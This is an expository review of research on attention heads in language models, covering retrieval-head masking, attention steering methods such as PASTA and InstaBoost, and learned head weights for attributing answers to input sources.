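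When a model answers exam questions without reasoning, masking its retrieval heads lowers its score no more than masking random heads does. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model answers such questions from memory. They found the same pattern for maths problems without reasoning, but the unmasked model solved only 2.5 percent of those, so its score could hardly fall.

They also say that masking heads affects facts rather than fluency. This seems true when they mask few heads, but with 100 masked, some outputs are barely coherent. One answer about a desert ends with "is a key to D Vixen". So part of the damage in the table may come from a general loss of coherence.

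Masking whole groups of heads can reveal effects that testing them individually misses. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either may have little effect while removing both has a large one. A head's average attention is also a poor guide to its importance. Kadem and Zheng cite Michel and colleagues, who found that some heads with high weights could be removed with almost no effect, while other, less prominent heads were critical.

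Random heads can be a weak comparison if retrieval heads are concentrated in layers that matter more in general. Two newer papers therefore drew their random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads. One of them, *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), studies a Qwen model that reads images as well as text. It reports that masking the top 58 retrieval heads, or 5 percent of the model's heads, caused severe failures at every text length and needle depth. Masking heads identified in texts of 8,000 tokens also reduced accuracy on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens, to 9.1 percent for text and zero for images.

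*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) studied models that count items by listing them in written reasoning. It used one set of inputs to choose the heads that locate the next item and another to test them. Masking these heads harmed a model's ability to name that item more than masking the same number of heads from the same layers did.

### Retrieval without copying

The retrieval score measures copying, so it can miss heads that help with answers that aren't copied. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which a head has to attend to "Eiffel Tower" to help the model answer "Yuki". The attended words don't match the output, so the score doesn't count the head's contribution.

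Their method, LOCOS, measures how much a head's output at each token favours the correct answer:

$$\phi_j = \alpha_j \,(u_y \cdot W_O v_j).$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$, $v_j$ is the token's value vector, $W_O$ maps that vector into the model's hidden state, and $u_y$ is the direction that raises the score of the correct answer $y$. This is the "weight times evidence" form again, applied to a single head. Unlike norm-weighted attention, it accounts for direction, so a long vector that doesn't favour the answer adds nothing.

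In their illustration, one head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while another puts a weight of only 0.08 there but contributes 1.3. A head's LOCOS score is its total contribution from the needle minus its average contribution from an equally long stretch of text elsewhere.

Gema and colleagues then disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in the model Qwen3-8B and tested it on questions whose answers can't be found by matching words. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer.

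| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L after disabling them |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Retrieval score from an ordinary needle test | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score from these questions | 0.337 |
| Attention on the needle compared with elsewhere | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The retrieval score therefore finds some heads that matter for these questions but misses many others. Much of the improvement comes from dropping the requirement that the attended word match the output, since disabling heads chosen only by comparing attention inside and outside the needle lowers the score to 0.148. In one of the six models, Gemma-3-27B, this simpler measure beat LOCOS. Disabling 20 heads chosen this way lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for 20 heads chosen by LOCOS.

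Disabling the heads LOCOS chooses might lower the score of the correct answer simply because LOCOS selects heads that raise it. Gema and colleagues therefore also disabled heads that contribute strongly to the answer from outside the needle, which did no more harm than disabling random heads. Disabling the LOCOS heads also left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts intact. But the questions testing those abilities are short, so the model might still have lost a more general ability to handle long texts.

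They disabled each head by replacing its query with an average query. This stops the head from directing its attention according to the question but leaves the value vectors in place, so it is closer to a test of attention than masking is. The result therefore shows that the answer depends on where these heads attend.

It doesn't show that every head in the group matters by itself. When Gema and colleagues tested heads individually on Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten heads with the largest effects also ranked in the top ten by LOCOS.

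### More attention without better answers

If a user asks a language model, "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", the right answer is yes, even if X is false. The ten models that Nguyen and Salim tested in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* attended more to a false claim when they got such questions wrong.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. Models answered only 25.1 percent of questions about false claims correctly when they checked whether the claim was true, compared with 75.8 percent when they didn't. Their attention was well localised for checking the claim, but the questions were about something else. An instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 percent for verbs such as "believe" and "suppose".

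Nguyen and Salim also reduced the attention on the claim while the model answered, by subtracting a constant from the claim's attention scores in every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B they subtracted 2, which cuts the claim's weight relative to other tokens to about a seventh. Accuracy rose from 73.9 to 82.4 percent, averaged over true and false claims. When they instead asked whether the claim was true, accuracy fell only from 80.7 to 79.6 percent, so the model had not simply become more likely to say yes.

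That is good evidence that attention to the claim caused some of this model's errors. In the other nine models, the same change had small, mixed or no effects, even though they also attended more to the claim when they answered wrongly. A difference in attention between right and wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that attention causes the errors.

Dangal and Shakya did the opposite and increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, but this brought no overall benefit. In OPT-1.3B, the change improved results by about 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and slightly worsened them at longer distances.

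Yet OPT-1.3B does depend on some of these words. Dangal and Shakya found that replacing prepositions with line breaks hurt its predictions more than replacing the same number of content words, at 16 of the 21 distances they measured. The replacement isn't neutral, because a line break has its own meaning, but the result suggests that the model's predictions can depend on a word even when more attention to it doesn't improve them.

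They also found that average attention predicts retrieval poorly. In one test, a model had to recall a made-up name from an earlier sentence and rank it above three other names. OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84 percent of trials at a distance of 80 tokens and 36 percent at 10 tokens, even though its average attention was much lower at 80. The sentences were also farther apart in the longer texts, which may have made them easier to distinguish. But a few retrieval heads could still find the right name while the average over all heads declines.

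### Boosting attention to a chosen span

In other experiments, boosting attention clearly changed the output. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, a method that lets a user emphasise part of a prompt. If $G$ is the set of emphasised tokens, PASTA changes the attention weights in selected heads to

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{C} \ \text{ if } j \in G, \qquad \alpha'_j = \frac{0.01\,\alpha_j}{C} \ \text{ otherwise,}$$

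where $C$ makes the new weights sum to 1. A span with 10 percent of a head's attention ends up with 92 percent.

To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, and kept those that ranked highly on every task. Steering 50 to 100 heads gave the best results for LLaMA-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent. The fourth column shows results with heads chosen without using the task being tested.

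| Task | Emphasised span | No steering | Heads chosen on other tasks | Heads chosen on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in JSON, a data format: valid format | Instruction | 60.0 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Answer in JSON: correct occupation | Instruction | 54.9 | 49.1 | 85.1 |
| Change "she" and "he" to "they" | Instruction | 71.8 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Name a person's occupation | First sentence of a biography | 87.4 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
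| Prefer a new fact to an old one | New fact | 58.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

Putting asterisks around the instruction lowered the share of valid JSON from 60.0 to 18.6 percent, so marking the text this way was not a substitute for changing the model's attention.

The JSON task also shows that too much emphasis on the instruction can make answers less accurate. With heads chosen on other tasks, LLaMA-7B used the right format more often but gave the correct occupation less often. In GPT-J, an older model, steering raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8 to 91.5 percent while correct answers fell from 25.1 to 18.6 percent, even though the JSON task had helped to choose the heads. The occupation is in the biography, which receives less attention when the instruction receives more.

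### Which heads, and how strong a boost

Steering every head made LLaMA-7B worse at the JSON task than no steering, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of heads is essential. However, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) steered every head successfully in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*. Their method, InstaBoost, adds the same constant $B$ to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head and layer. In an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, it matched or beat PASTA and the other methods they compared on 15 tasks.

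The strength of the boost may explain much of this difference. PASTA multiplies the emphasised tokens' weights by 100 relative to the others, while adding a constant of 2 multiplies them by only 7.4. The example below shows the effect of each on two invented heads.

| Head | Original attention on the instruction | After PASTA | After adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already uses the instruction | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
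| Does something else | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

PASTA redirects half the attention of the unrelated head, which would disrupt its normal function. The smaller boost barely changes that head, so it matters less which heads are chosen. Guardieiro and colleagues make a similar argument for small boosts, and warn that a large one can suppress information needed for the answer. The two papers used different models, so other explanations remain possible.

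Another method, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), sets the size of the boost separately for each head. It chooses a target share of attention for the span and multiplies the span's weights by the target divided by the current share. If the target is 0.30 and the current share is 0.10, the span's weights triple. The method then rescales all the weights to sum to 1, so the span's new share is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.90), or 0.25. Guardieiro and colleagues found that this approach could make answers less relevant, perhaps because it pushes every head towards the same target regardless of what that head usually does.

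Newer methods choose where to intervene in other ways. *DySCO* (2026) scales attention while a model generates text. It uses heads selected for how much they attend to relevant context in realistic tasks, whether or not they copy. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) changes the key vectors of the highlighted tokens before the model computes its attention scores. This works with fast implementations of attention that never store all the weights, and it beat strong baselines on standard tests.

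### Why boosting function words did not help

Dangal and Shakya likely found no benefit because of the span they boosted. An instruction contains information that should change the answer, and it competes with the rest of the prompt. But a comma or an article has little information of its own to pass on, and the model may already have used whatever the token's hidden state contains. The choice of heads can't explain the result, because InstaBoost also adds a constant in every head and layer.

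The boost may also have been weaker than it looks. Adding 2 to the scores of tokens with 30 percent of a head's attention should raise their share to 76 percent, so the measured average rise of 16 to 24 percent is surprisingly small. Unless these tokens already had about four fifths of the attention, either the measurement must have missed much of the change or the bias had less effect than the formula implies.

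Copying accounts for some of the successes. In the task with the new fact, the emphasised span contains the answer, and the first sentence of a biography usually states the person's occupation. Extra attention to these spans can copy the answer into the output, much as retrieval heads do. But copying can't account for the gains in producing JSON or replacing pronouns, where the model has to follow an instruction. Attention can therefore also matter when the model isn't copying, if the span contains something the task requires.

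Boosting shows what happens when a span gets far more attention than usual, but it doesn't show that the model's original answer depended on that span. To test that for a retrieval head, an experimenter could leave the head switched on and remove only its weight on the needle, then restore the weight and change "Dolores Park" to the name of another park. If the answer failed without the weight and changed to match the new name, the output would depend on both the attention and the words.

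## Learning from deletion experiments which attention heads to trust

People who read attention weights usually want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Bastings and Filippova ask why anyone would use attention for this when saliency methods, such as gradients and leave-one-out, are designed for it. They assume the reader is a developer trying to understand a model, who needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one. They see no good argument for using attention in that case.

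The model computes attention weights anyway, which could be a reason to use them, but Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network. Integrated gradients need one gradient per step, and leave-one-out needs $n + 1$ forward passes for a text of $n$ words. Bastings and Filippova accept that attention may suit other goals, and cite an experiment in which supervised attention helped people finish a task faster.

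Leave-one-out takes a lot of computation on long inputs. For a 2,000-token document, explaining a single answer takes 2,001 forward passes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore use attention weights to predict what such deletions would show. Their method, AT2, runs one large set of deletion experiments and learns from the results how much to trust each attention head. In doing so, they largely concede Bastings and Filippova's point, because they judge attention by how well it predicts the effects of deletion.

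### Fitting head weights to deletion effects

AT2 divides the input into sources, which can be tokens, sentences or passages. The model first answers with the whole input in place. Let $a_h(s)$ be the attention mass that head $h$ puts on source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. AT2 gives every head in every layer a coefficient $\theta_h$ and scores each source by

$$w(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_h(s).$$

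If all the coefficients are equal, this is ordinary averaged attention, which is where training starts.

To learn better coefficients, AT2 deletes each source with probability one half and computes the probability $p(v)$ that the model now gives to its original answer. Here $v_s$ is 1 if source $s$ remains and 0 if it doesn't. AT2 repeats this with new random deletions and chooses the coefficients that maximise

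$$\text{corr}\Big(\sum_s v_s\, w(s),\ \ \ln \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(v)}\Big),$$

averaged over many training texts. The first term is the total score of the remaining sources. The second converts the probability to log-odds, which suit a linear prediction better because they can take any value.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 forward passes. Explaining a new answer then needs only the first formula, with no deletions.

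AT2 partly accounts for the mixing of information between tokens. It deletes a source by blocking attention to its tokens in every layer and head, so no other token can pass on their content. The training target therefore measures dependence on the words themselves, rather than on the hidden states at their positions. But the score still uses only attention to the source's own positions. If the model takes the source's information from another token that has already collected it, every $a_h(s)$ may be small, and no choice of coefficients can correct the score.

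### An example with two heads

Suppose a user gives a language model the three sentences below and asks when the meeting is. The model answers "tomorrow" with a probability of 0.88 if the second sentence is included and 0.12 if it is deleted, whether or not the other two are deleted. The attention weights are invented, and the rest of each head's attention goes to the question.

| Sentence | Head 1 | Head 2 | Average | Learned score |
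|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello everyone. | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Let's meet tomorrow. | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Next month I'm on leave. | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Correlation with deletion effects | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.99 |

The greeting is an attention sink for head 2, so averaging attention across heads ranks the greeting first. Over the eight possible combinations of deleted sentences, the best coefficients are 1 for head 1 and −0.17 for head 2. Only their ratio matters, because rescaling the scores doesn't change a correlation. Scores computed with these coefficients rank the correct sentence first by a wide margin.

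The average's correlation of 0.62 is only slightly better than the 0.58 produced by giving all three sentences the same score. Equal scores do this well because the more sentences someone deletes, the more likely it is that the second is among them.

One set of coefficients has to work for thousands of texts, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected some heads to be more useful than others, partly because of earlier work on retrieval heads. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, averaged attention scored a seemingly arbitrary token highest, while AT2 picked out words related to the answer.

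AT2 provides evidence about which words matter, but a large coefficient for a head doesn't show that the model's prediction depends on that head. If two heads always attend to the same passages, either one predicts the deletion effects equally well, even if the model uses only one of them.

### Accuracy and cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which summarised news articles and answered questions from supplied texts. They also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, to find which parts of its written reasoning influenced its final answer. They measured how far the answer's log-probability fell after they deleted the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions.

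AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients. It did about as well as a method that, like LIME, fits a new linear model to many deletions for every answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention was quite inaccurate. The costs differ greatly:

| Method | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|
| Averaged attention | almost none if the weights are stored |
| AT2 | less than half a forward pass |
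| Gradient | one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | one gradient per step |
| Separate linear model | 32 to 256 forward passes |
| Leave-one-out | one forward pass per source |

AT2 took about an eighth as long as a backward pass, even including the time to recompute the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't store. After about 2,000 answers, the time AT2 saves over running 32 deletions per answer makes up for the time spent training it.

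The comparison with gradients doesn't settle Bastings and Filippova's challenge, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words by the size of the gradient, which measures sensitivity rather than saliency. AT2 also has an advantage because the tests use the same kind of deletion as its training. A test that replaced the text instead of deleting it would be more independent of that training.

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, include a stronger competitor. They learn head weights in the same way for models that reason about images, with image regions as the sources. One of their baselines, AttnLRP, passes relevance back from the output through each layer, which is among the approaches Bastings and Filippova discuss as alternatives to attention. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking over five kinds of task:

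| Method | Rank correlation | Fall in log-probability, top five regions | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Learned head weights match AttnLRP in about a hundredth of the time, though they again have the advantage of being trained on deletions. Averaged attention is closer to random scores than to any of the other methods.

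How much the learning helps depends on the model. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid the top-ranked passages and images of a document and measured how much further the answer's log-probability per token fell than when they hid random ones. In MiniCPM-o 4.5, plain averaging of the later layers scored 0.105 on this measure, and training the head weights raised the score to 0.432. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, averaging already scored 0.351, close to the 0.368 from leave-one-out deletion, which needed 16 extra forward passes. Training raised the score only to 0.374. A developer can't tell from the attention weights alone how much training would help in their model.

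Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested AT2 by measuring answer accuracy rather than deletion effects. They used its scores to drop unimportant passages from the input, then asked the model the same question again. On questions that require combining two passages, the answers became more accurate, and the gain was larger than when the passages were selected using averaged attention or 32 deletions per answer.

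### Human marks as the training target

Mihaila's ExpNet also uses the weights of separate heads, but it learns to predict which words were marked as the reason for a label. For each word, it receives two weights from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer, one from the classification token to the word and one from the word to the classification token. People marked the words in the hateful posts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked them, in imitation of people, in the film reviews and ungrammatical sentences used for training.

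A training target made from human marks rewards plausibility but contains no information about the classifier. An annotator who marks "idiots" in "These idiots ruin every match" gives ExpNet the same target whether the classifier relies on "idiots" or on "ruin". Training on deletion effects would instead reward faithfulness, because it would push the scores towards the word the classifier relies on. However, the attention weights may not contain enough information to produce either plausible or faithful scores.

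One of Mihaila's own results illustrates the difference. BERT's classifier uses only the final hidden state of the classification token. In the last layer, the weights from other words to that token affect only those words' own hidden states, so overwriting these weights would not change the prediction. Yet on hateful posts, a version of ExpNet that used only these weights agreed with annotators better than the full version did (token F1 of 0.503 against 0.473). The weights may still reflect what earlier layers computed.

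ExpNet processes 13.9 texts per second, compared with 0.12 for LIME and 0.20 for integrated gradients. But Mihaila reports no deletion test. A simple one would compare deleting the words ExpNet selects with deleting the same number of random words.

Yan and colleagues' results show that methods can rank differently on the two standards. On documents, hiding the evidence that leave-one-out selected damaged Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's answers slightly more than hiding what averaged attention selected. Yet averaged attention agreed better with the evidence people had marked. It ranked a marked item above an unmarked one 83 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best other method.

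### Transfer to new tasks and models

In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. For Llama and Phi, however, both the general collection and the test tasks involved responding to a supplied text, so the coefficients only had to transfer between fairly similar tasks.

Kang and colleagues found larger losses when they transferred head weights between different kinds of image. Weights learned from mathematical problems had a rank correlation of 0.54 on documents, compared with 0.70 for weights learned from documents. They report that most such transfers keep 75 to 90 percent of the original score. But random scores reach 0.32 on documents, so the weights learned from mathematics keep only 58 percent of the improvement over chance. Training on a mixture of all five kinds of task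 raised the correlation on documents to 0.74.

Mihaila tested transfer more strictly by leaving out each task in turn, but measured only agreement with people and used only BERT. Neither approach has produced head weights that transfer from one model to another, and AT2 has to learn new coefficients for every model. These tests also used small models, with about 9 billion parameters or fewer.

### Indirect sources and facts the model already knows

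In long conversations, information can reach an answer indirectly, through other tokens. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) studied customer-service conversations in which a model's answer may rest on its own earlier summary of what a user said or a database returned. Applied once with Llama 3.1 8B, AT2 found only 21.0 percent of the original sources in airline and retail conversations, and averaged attention found 18.6 percent. Tang and colleagues then traced the sources of each earlier turn that a method had found. This raised the two figures to 88.0 and 89.1 percent, so tracing the intermediate steps helped far more than learning the head weights.

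They also measured F1 for the links between turns, and neither averaged attention nor AT2 was consistently better. With tracing, averaged attention scored 52.5 and AT2 scored 40.3 on Llama, but on Qwen2.5-7B averaged attention scored 55.0 and AT2 scored 62.8. These scores don't measure faithfulness, because language models annotated the correct links and the attention weights came from models that were only reading conversations GPT-4.1 had written.

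*AttnTrace* (2025) reports that its own method has higher precision and recall than AT2 at finding text that an attacker has planted in a long input, but takes more computation per answer.

Deletion effects also have a limitation when the model already knows a fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage barely changes its answer, so the passage gets a low score. The paper tested four attribution methods other than AT2, but AT2 probably has the same limitation because it learns from deletion effects.

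When a model would have given the same answer without a passage, a low score for that passage is correct, so calling the score unfaithful seems wrong. A user who wants a citation to check the answer needs to know whether the passage supports the answer, and deleting the passage can't establish that.
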